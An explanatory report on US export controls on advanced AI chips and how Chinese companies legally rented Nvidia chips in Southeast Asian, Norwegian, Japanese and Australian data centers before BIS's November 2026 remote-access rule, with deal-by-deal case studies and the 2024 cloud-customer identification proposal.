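# How Chinese AI companies legally rented restricted US chips abroad before November 2026

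## What the chip controls covered and why renting was legal

Until November 19, 2026, Chinese companies needed a US license to buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, whether for use in Shanghai or Malaysia, and US policy was to refuse it. But they could generally rent the same chips in a foreign data center without a license.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a large model can occupy thousands of these chips for months. A developer can buy the chips and build a data center around them, or rent time on someone else's. Sellers of that time include hyperscalers, which are very large general cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and neoclouds, which are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Many sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning raw computing capacity on which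 customers run their own software. The customer uploads data and code, runs the code on the rented chips, and downloads the result without touching the hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning goods, software and technical know-how. BIS's *Export* (2016) defines an export chiefly as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS guidance describes a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user" of an item within one foreign country.

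Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so many never pass through the United States. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Wiley lawyers explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that since the 2023 revision, this rule has applied worldwide whenever the purchaser, consignee or end user is a company headquartered in China.

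### The controls on owning chips

BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. They stopped unlicensed sales to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best products. The test combined a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800 instead. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test. The new test used "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, along with performance per unit of chip area. This change ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800.

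The same revision closed a simpler way around the rules. A Chinese company could have set up a subsidiary in, say, Singapore and bought the chips there. From November 17, 2023, a headquarters test required exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, include China and Hong Kong. The regulation, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, gives "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" operating abroad as its example of a company caught by the test. So the drafters had cloud computing in mind in 2023, but their rule covered Chinese cloud companies that bought chips and did not cover Chinese companies that were only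 a cloud's customers.

For a while it was unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule folded the test, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the industry's confusion. BIS ended it on May 31, 2026, by stating in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement dated from 2023, remained in force, and covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were.

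Chinese companies could still buy the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit under the thresholds. It scores about 2,370 on the 2023 performance measure, just below BIS's threshold of 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, which halted sales, but in July it promised to grant the licenses. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, treats the H20 as the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally obtain before the next change of policy.

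That change came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip that Tang and Tran put at about six times the power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) wrote the decision into the regulations in January. BIS would now judge such applications case by case instead of with a presumption of denial. Under the new conditions, shipments to China could not exceed half the equivalent volume for US customers, and the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government would collect a 25 percent tariff. Applicants also had to disclose prospective remote users and block unauthorized ones. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

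As a result, a company that installed H200s in China under license had to account for who used them remotely, while a Chinese company that rented the more powerful Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia did not.

The H100, H200 and H20 belong to Hopper, the chip generation Nvidia launched in 2022. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300, which pair Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 counts as one, a B200 as a little over two, and an H20 as roughly 0.15. The unit is crude because it ignores memory. An H200 counts the same as an H100 despite holding far more data, and an H20 is much better at running trained models than its arithmetic speed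 suggests.

### Why computing time was a service

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing, the sale of computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in a formal advisory opinion that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or technical instructions that were not public, that transmission would be an export, but the computing would still be a service outside the regulations.

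BIS explained that, as a result, a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality and would not ordinarily count as the exporter if a foreign customer took the results of its computation across a border.

BIS issued two more opinions on the subject. Its index, *Advisory Opinions*, lists one from January 2011 on cloud computing and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers customers who use software on a provider's server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so BIS again found no export of software, though it acknowledged that some technology might cross the border. DeButts (2014) read the three opinions together as a complete account of how a provider could legally serve customers abroad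 without an export authorization.

The 2009 opinion rested on the facts in the company's request, and BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Those facts dated from 2008 and involved shared pools of machines and a provider that could not see what its customers ran. A Chinese AI company that reserves thousands of specific Nvidia chips for several years is a different sort of customer. But the opinion's central reasoning does not depend on pooling, because nothing ships to the renter of a dedicated cluster either.

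Pooling did matter to another of BIS's answers. At the time, a license exception let exporters send certain computers abroad without a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS held that the condition still applied when the owner used the computer to provide an unregulated service, but it made an allowance for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. So from the start BIS accepted that it could control remote use indirectly, through conditions on the hardware.

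Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise says that BIS had the authority to attach remote-access conditions to AI chip exports but had historically not used it. The H200 licenses were a partial exception. Countries such as Malaysia presented a further obstacle, because BIS did not require a license for ordinary sales there and so had no license to attach conditions to.

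### One rack, five situations

A hypothetical example is a single cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 system in the summer of 2026. It holds 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 180 H100s.

The seller needs a license to ship the rack to Shanghai because China is a controlled destination. It needs one whether the rack leaves from California or Taiwan, since the foreign direct product rule covers shipments from Taiwan. BIS reviews license applications for Blackwell chips with a presumption of denial.

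If the buyer is instead a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company and the rack will stay in Malaysia, the seller needs a license and will probably not get one. BIS did not then enforce a license requirement for Malaysia as a destination, but the headquarters test depends on where the subsidiary's parent is based. In the May 2026 guidance, BIS told bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing equipment already installed.

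If a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought the rack and rented all 72 chips to a Chinese AI developer, neither the sale nor the rental needed a license. The buyer was not Chinese and was in a country where BIS enforced no license requirement. The rental was a service and, on the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, outside the EAR. A separate control on supercomputers did not apply either, since it covered only machines located in or bound for China and the other embargoed destinations. The large rental deals in Southeast Asia used this arrangement. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Wiley's lawyers concluded that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving this kind of remote access, and they traced the position to the 2009 opinion. Tan calls such rentals "perfectly legal".

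The legal position is slightly less clear because the headquarters test applies to chips "for" a China-headquartered entity, and in its May 2026 guidance BIS limited its promise of non-enforcement to chips that were not for such entities. If the Malaysian operator orders the rack only because a Chinese developer has already signed a lease on it, the rack might count as "for" the developer. A new tenant might also count as a change of end user, and so as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, reports that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Such an assertion could be based on either of these ambiguities.

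The stronger reading still favors the operators. BIS's 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, describes its control on remote access as new and as "a logical extension of existing controls". If the headquarters test had already reached every data center with a Chinese tenant, BIS would have had little to extend. BIS had also had a rule about Chinese cloud companies for three years without writing one about Chinese cloud customers.

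The legal case for renting is, if anything, simpler when the chips are in the United States. An American data center company that buys chips for use in the country exports nothing, and according to Tan the same holds for a US subsidiary of a foreign parent. The Chinese developer then rents time from abroad, as in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a control on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which could have applied if the developer downloaded its model after training, but BIS never enforced it. Tan thinks that Chinese companies probably did rent inside the United States but finds much less information about it than about Southeast Asia. He suggests that they preferred third countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence on activity inside its own borders.

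Last, suppose that someone flies the rack to China after it has run lawfully in Malaysia for a year. That is a re-export of a controlled item, and it needs a license just as the shipment to Shanghai did. Without one it is smuggling, even if the original sale was lawful. The operator would also need a license to sell the rack to its Chinese tenant, even if it stayed in Malaysia, because that is an in-country transfer to a company headquartered in China.

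### What stayed unlawful

Under the 2009 opinion, one part of the EAR still applied to cloud providers. Section 744.6 restricts what US persons may do for certain weapons programs, including providing services as well as goods. BIS told the company that it would need a license if it knew that its computing would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. BIS later extended the section to support for military intelligence in China and several other countries. Because the section covers only US persons, it applies to Microsoft everywhere but mostly does not apply to a Malaysian neocloud with no American staff.

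According to BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), a neighboring provision on military end users restricts the export, re-export and transfer of listed items to military users in China. It would prohibit an unlicensed sale of listed equipment to a Chinese military institute, but it has no separate rule for selling the institute computing time.

The EAR also forbid anyone, including renters and providers, to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. This is presumably why BIS felt it had to reassure data center operators in May 2026. A company that rented time on chips it knew were smuggled could not rely on the cloud opinions.

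An August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risk to Chinese companies of using Southeast Asian computing power is rising"), agrees that renting in Southeast Asia did not in itself break US law. It names three things that did break it: moving the chips to China, hiding the real customer behind a shell company with false documents, and, for companies on either of two US blacklists, renting without a license.

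Smuggling chips clearly violates the EAR, but using a shell company may not. The EAR prohibit false statements to the US government, made directly or through someone else, in connection with an export, re-export or transfer. A shell company that lies to get chips out of Nvidia's supply chain breaks that rule. A shell company that lies to a cloud provider about who will use chips already installed, in a rental that needs no license, may have committed fraud or broken its contract. An EAR violation is harder to identify in that case, unless the lie also appeared in the paperwork for a chip shipment.

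Caijing and the regulations differ on the blacklists. One of these is the Entity List, on which BIS puts foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. BIS's *Control Policy* places the license requirements for these companies in section 744.11 of the EAR, and the requirements apply to exports, re-exports and transfers of items. BIS did not regard computing capacity as an item, so as the text is written, a listed company that rented existing chips in Malaysia did not breach them. Caijing cites no provision to the contrary. Tan, discussing how a future law might work, expects that it would "presumably" restrict Entity List companies automatically, which suggests that the existing rules did not. Caijing's reading is more plausible where an operator bought chips specifically for a listed tenant, because the government could then argue that the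 tenant was the end user of the shipment.

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones. It then suspended the extension from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Like the original restrictions, the extension applied to items, so it changed who could receive chips but did not affect companies that rented them.

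Caijing's claim is better supported for the other blacklist, the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals. Treasury sanctions cover services, and BIS had warned the company in 2009 that it might need Treasury's permission to serve some customers. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of an American cloud provider with a user in Iran. Under BIS's interpretation the provider exports no software, but under Treasury's rules it illegally exports a service. A US provider that rented chips to a Chinese company on the Treasury list would face the same problem. But being on the Entity List does not by itself bring a company under Treasury sanctions.

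## How Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company could use restricted chips abroad as long as the chips belonged to a company with no Chinese parent. Rental deals therefore split the work of running an AI cluster among four or five firms.

### Who did what in a rental deal

Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which assembles them into racks. An operator, usually a neocloud or a telecommunications company, buys the racks. Some operators have their own buildings, while others rent space from a data center company that supplies the hall, electricity and cooling but owns none of the chips. The Chinese tenant then leases a number of chips or an amount of computing power from the operator. Large tenants often sign through a subsidiary in Singapore. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used one called Spring, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba has used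 one called Apex Enterprise Solutions.

These contracts are normally private, but Reuters obtained internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore operator that Washington blacklisted in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries Reuters' summary of 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or who used the equipment, so the records are better evidence of how the parties structured their contracts than of which chips ran where.

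Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary made some of its largest equipment purchases from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. To house its servers, it agreed to lease 96 megawatts of capacity for seven years from YTL DC South, part of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to an entry from May 2025. The agreement was worth $897 million, or about $1.3 million per megawatt per year, and required a $300 million bank guarantee. The chips were by far the largest expense. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs more than $3 million to buy and draws roughly 0.12 megawatts, so housing it at that rate would cost about $160,000 a year.

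Alibaba's subsidiary seems to have advanced much of that money. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, or about $3.45 million per system in both cases. Megaspeed's own order for 249 GB300 units cost $804 million, or $3.2 million each before extra components. So if Apex's systems were 72-chip racks, as the price suggests, its deposits roughly covered the cost of hardware that Megaspeed would have owned.

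The two deposits may overlap, because both entries amend the same agreement. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), another Reuters story on the same records, also calls the second deposit an order.

Some of the customer entries match Megaspeed's purchases exactly. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and Megaspeed ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity for delivery by February 28, 2026 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Megaspeed ordered 249 GB300 racks in July 2025. Nvidia's specifications list 180 petaflops per rack in 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of exactly 44,820. Megaspeed therefore appears to have bought hardware to fill particular leases. The headquarters test was least clear for purchases of this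 kind.

Megaspeed had committed to seven years of space, but Apex's agreement ran only to March 2028. Megaspeed would have needed a renewal or a new tenant for about four of those years. Longer leases reduce the risk of being left without a tenant, and Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing capacity for five to seven years.

Smaller deals could be arranged quickly. In 2024 Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100 chips. According to NDTV's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, his company installed more than 300 of the servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, that June. Three weeks later they were running AI workloads for a company in Beijing. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold about 2,400 H100s.

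### Sending data and retrieving the model

Once the machines are running, the tenant's engineers log in from China over an encrypted connection. The data they upload is much larger than the model they download. A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. These take up about 60 terabytes, and uploading them at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and downloads in under 15 minutes at that speed. Five petabytes of video would take more than six weeks to upload.

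The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data for building AI models in Malaysian data centers, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune. Flying very large datasets can be faster than sending them over the internet, and it avoids a conspicuous online transfer across the border. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report.

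*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use overseas chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader commented that latency should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were probably the bigger obstacle.

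The network delay between Southeast Asia and China probably has little effect on training. The chips exchange results many times a minute during training, but they do so inside the same building. The connection to China carries commands, progress reports and occasional copies of the model, which a delay of a fraction of a second barely affects. The delay would matter if a company tried to split a single training run between chips in Malaysia and chips in China.

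### INF Tech in Jakarta

The best-documented small deal involved INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how it worked.

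Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built them into GB200 racks. Aivres then found INF Tech as a customer for the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Representatives of Fudan University took part in the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. Indosat bought the 32 racks only after the contract was signed, and installed them at its site in Jakarta. It paid about $100 million for the hardware, which is separate from the rent INF Tech paid.

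Each rack holds 72 chips, so the cluster has 2,304 chips at about $43,000 each. ChinaTalk, following the research group Epoch AI, counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, which makes the cluster equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 in an ordinary server is closer to 2.25 H100s, which would give a total of about 5,200. The higher figure fits this cluster better because the chips run faster in a GB200 rack than in an ordinary server.

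Tan considers this enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" too little to train new ones. That is fair in comparison with the largest American clusters, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. INF Tech's cluster has nearly three times the combined arithmetic speed of those chips.

Tan writes that INF Tech "has been remotely accessing" the chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that workers were still installing the servers in October 2025, so it is unclear how many were running when the story appeared. The chips went to Jakarta and INF Tech only gained the use of them, although PC Gamer reports that they "made their way to China".

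INF Tech told the Journal that it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulations.

Aivres supplied several of these deals. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, while Asia Times calls Aivres Inspur's US subsidiary. A one-third stake would leave Aivres outside the rule that extended the Entity List to majority-owned companies, even if that rule were not suspended. As an American company, Aivres could buy from Nvidia in the United States without an export license. Asia Times, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell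 computers. The servers' eventual users included ByteDance and Alibaba. By December 2026, Nvidia was telling Reuters it did not plan to sell to Aivres.

### The leases of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Oracle provides ByteDance's most important foreign cluster from Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. ChinaTalk had a confirmed chip count for INF Tech but not for this cluster, which it called the biggest variable in its estimate of China's rented computing power.

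In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian neocloud, planned to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 chips, for ByteDance's AI research. The division of roles was the same as in Jakarta. According to Tom's Hardware, Aivres would supply the racks, Aolani would formally own and operate them, and Nvidia had no objection provided the cluster complied with export controls. The cluster would have about as much computing power as 90,000 H100s.

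The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* puts the cost of the planned hardware at more than $2.5 billion. An Aolani spokesman said the company was then operating about $100 million of hardware, roughly 4 percent of that sum. ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

ByteDance's deal in Norway is smaller, but there is stronger evidence that it was running. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) draws on documents that Nscale, a British neocloud, filed for a US share listing. The documents list Spring, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, only as a significant customer. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so ByteDance was paying for the service that year. These filings are better evidence than anonymous accounts of a planned cluster because companies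 risk legal penalties for false statements in them.

Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed were larger. If the 440 Blackwell systems in the March 2025 records were full racks, they would equal about 79,000 H100s, and the 615 systems would equal about 111,000. Other entries cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. According to AsiaOne, Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The US government blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed, and Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

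Reuters could not confirm that Megaspeed delivered this capacity, and the records do not identify its end users. Separately, eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba trained Qwen, its main family of models, on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that ByteDance did the same with its Doubao models. According to Tan, both companies "seem to have primarily relied" on such chips for their most advanced models. Neither account links a particular model to a particular lease.

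Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, rented chips in Japan before it signed its biggest deal in Southeast Asia. Tan reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to between 34,000 and 38,000 H100s. Like the deals in Norway and Australia, this one shows that the arrangement could work in any country to which Nvidia's chips could go without a US license, and did not depend on Malaysian or Indonesian law.

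Tencent's deal to rent chips from Oracle became public in October 2026. ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, calls it Tencent's largest lease outside China, covering more than 100,000 chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia. The lease costs about $7 billion over five years. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) adds that Tencent would pay an estimated 30 percent upfront and use the chips to train its next models.

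Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips their deal covers, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). The cluster could equal 100,000 H100s if the chips are Hopper, or around 250,000 if they are Blackwell. The price could fit either. It works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing puts at 43 percent below standard H100 rates, and that might suggest older hardware. But over five years it adds up to $70,000 per chip, and Indosat paid about $43,000 per Blackwell chip, so Oracle could plausibly cover its costs with Blackwell too, given a large customer that pays early.

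| Tenant and operator | Place | Chips | H100-equivalents | First reported | Status when reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing company, Derek Aw's company | Brisbane | 300+ H100 servers | about 2,400 | 2024 | Running | NDTV |
| INF Tech, Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 in GB200 racks | about 5,800 | November 2025 | Installation under way in October 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| ByteDance, Oracle | Johor | Unknown | Unknown | Before mid-2026 | Extent unknown | ChinaTalk |
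| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | about 36,000 in GB200 racks | about 90,000 | Early 2026 | Mostly planned | The Standard |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | 2,000+ B200 | 4,500 or more | September 2026 | Earning revenue in 2025 | Morales |
| Alibaba (Apex), Megaspeed | Southeast Asia | 440 and 615 systems, perhaps overlapping | 79,000 to 190,000, if full racks | December 2026 | Under contract, delivery unconfirmed | The Straits Times |
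| Tencent, Japanese provider | Japan | 15,000 B200 | 34,000 to 38,000 | December 2025 | Under contract | Tan |
| Tencent, Oracle | Southeast Asia | about 100,000, type unknown | 100,000 to 250,000 | October 2026 | Under contract | Downing |

### Why Southeast Asia

Chinese tenants could have found cheaper energy in the Gulf states, but BIS had required licenses for advanced chips going there since 2023. It did not enforce such a requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Singapore until November 2026.

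Johor also has more electricity and land than Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait and where many Chinese technology companies have their regional offices. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much of both, and has allowed only limited growth since 2022. Johor is in the same time zone as Beijing, which is convenient for engineers who supervise training runs. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, attributes the boom to the country's location, natural resources and investor-friendly government, and names ByteDance and Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars in Johor. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that nearly half of Johor's data center capacity in 2027 would include AI processors such as Nvidia's.

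Operators could build so quickly because banks lent them the money. In October 2026, seven banks lent DayOne, a Singapore-based data center developer, another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its Johor sites, doubling the total it had raised for them since 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

A long lease with a large Chinese company makes such loans easier to get because it gives the lender a predictable income. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) covers the wider slowdown after BIS restricted remote access in November 2026. The longer Chinese version in Yicai supports the link between leases and loans. It describes a company with a data center in Johor and Chinese customers that was trying to borrow more, and some of its lenders postponed the decision, citing due diligence. Morales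 reports that in Norway, the ByteDance contract helped Nscale win much larger deals with Microsoft and the American AI developer Anthropic.

Forecasts for the region differ partly because they measure different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, predicted in May 2026 that computing services from Southeast Asia's main data centers would earn more than $10 billion that year. Tan cites a projection that the region's whole data center market will exceed $30 billion by 2030, and puts US hyperscalers' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion.

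Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips accounted for only part of this growth. Chen Jingwei of the market research firm IDC told Yicai that the boom of 2024 to 2026 had several causes, including local e-commerce, industry moving out of China, government incentives and the US chip controls. Many of the buyers were also local. *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* (Ho, 2026) lists the Singaporean shopping platform Shopee and YTL among the biggest buyers of AI chips for data centers, with middlemen now the second-largest group. A middleman's purchase may not show who will eventually use the chips. Someone in the AI chip industry told Yicai that local demand could not absorb the region's output if operators lost their Chinese customers. This is one person's judgment, but the lenders' caution suggests that they share some of the worry.

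Chinese companies also built their own data centers, separate from the capacity they rented. Alibaba Cloud opened two in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). Thailand approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht (roughly $24 billion) the same year. The headquarters test barred both companies from buying restricted Nvidia chips for these buildings, so the amount invested is a poor guide to how many such chips they used. Chinese data center owners could still host chips that belonged to someone else. Megaspeed's landlords in Malaysia, for example, included GDS, a Chinese data center company.

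### Training abroad and serving users from China

The large Chinese developers tended to train models on rented chips abroad and then run them for Chinese users on chips in China. Training uses thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips must constantly combine their results, so a slow or unreliable chip delays all the others. Running a model for users, called inference, is easier to divide up because each copy of the model runs on a small group of chips and answers its own share of requests. A company can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

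Inference also suits the chips that Chinese companies could buy legally. A model's parameters must move from memory to the processor for each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference. Chinese-made chips were also gaining market share. Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, against Nvidia's 55 percent, according to IDC figures cited by eWeek. eWeek considers inference a more realistic opportunity for Chinese suppliers than training, which it regards as harder.

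Data rules also encouraged companies to train models abroad and run them in China. Chinese law restricts the export of personal data, so a company can train a model abroad on public text and code far more easily than on its Chinese users' conversations. It can then bring the trained model home and do any further training on user data there. Running the model in China also keeps new conversations inside the country.

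According to Yicai, Chinese cloud companies rented chips in Southeast Asia for inference as well as training. ByteDance in particular had reason to serve users from there, since it runs more than a dozen AI apps and wants to compete with Google and OpenAI worldwide, according to The Decoder. A data center in Johor could sensibly serve users in Jakarta or Manila.

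## The January 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would also have required them to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model.

The proposal, which never took effect, was mainly an identification and reporting rule. It would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting restricted chips unless the Commerce Department took a further step against that company or its country. It also would not have covered foreign operators that owned their chips, which were the suppliers in most of the known deals in Southeast Asia.

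### Two executive orders and a separate question about chips

The proposal began as a measure against hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The department had 180 days to write the regulations, according to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*. The department missed that deadline. It published a preliminary request for comment in September 2021 and received 21 replies.

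President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, added two duties for American providers. They would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers too. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented the order as a further response to the national emergency over cyberattacks that Trump's order had addressed.

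Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Commerce therefore did not have to treat computing time as an export, which BIS had declined to do since 2009. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) notes that the new rules would have been separate from the EAR.

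BIS had separately asked for comments on Chinese companies' use of restricted chips through the cloud when it revised the chip controls in October 2023. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, replied that a control would bring limited benefits and greater drawbacks, including the loss of visibility into Chinese AI development. CSET thought that if BIS acted anyway, it would have to regulate the conduct of US persons. BIS could bar them from renting advanced chips to anyone in China, or from renting any chips to particular users. Either control would have covered an American provider in Malaysia but not a Malaysian one.

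Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, were more favorable to controls. They told BIS that providers could already use their billing systems to measure each customer's computing, and could cut a customer off at any time, which nobody can do with a chip that has been sold. Microsoft opposed a blanket ban on Chinese remote access and suggested cybersecurity requirements for providers, according to Weber's *Microsoft suggests Commerce Dept. adopt mandatory cybersecurity controls for AI chip providers* (2024).

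Days before the January proposal appeared, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Reuters that restricted chips were in American cloud data centers and that "we also have to think about closing down that avenue". But none of the duties BIS proposed depended on whether a customer was using restricted chips.

### What providers would have had to do

The proposal covered any US person that rented out computing infrastructure, provided the infrastructure belonged to a US person or operated in the United States. "US person" included companies organized under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It did not include American companies' foreign subsidiaries, which commenters had argued in 2021 were beyond the scope of Trump's order. The proposal covered dedicated servers as well as shared ones, so a customer could not have avoided the rule by reserving a whole cluster.

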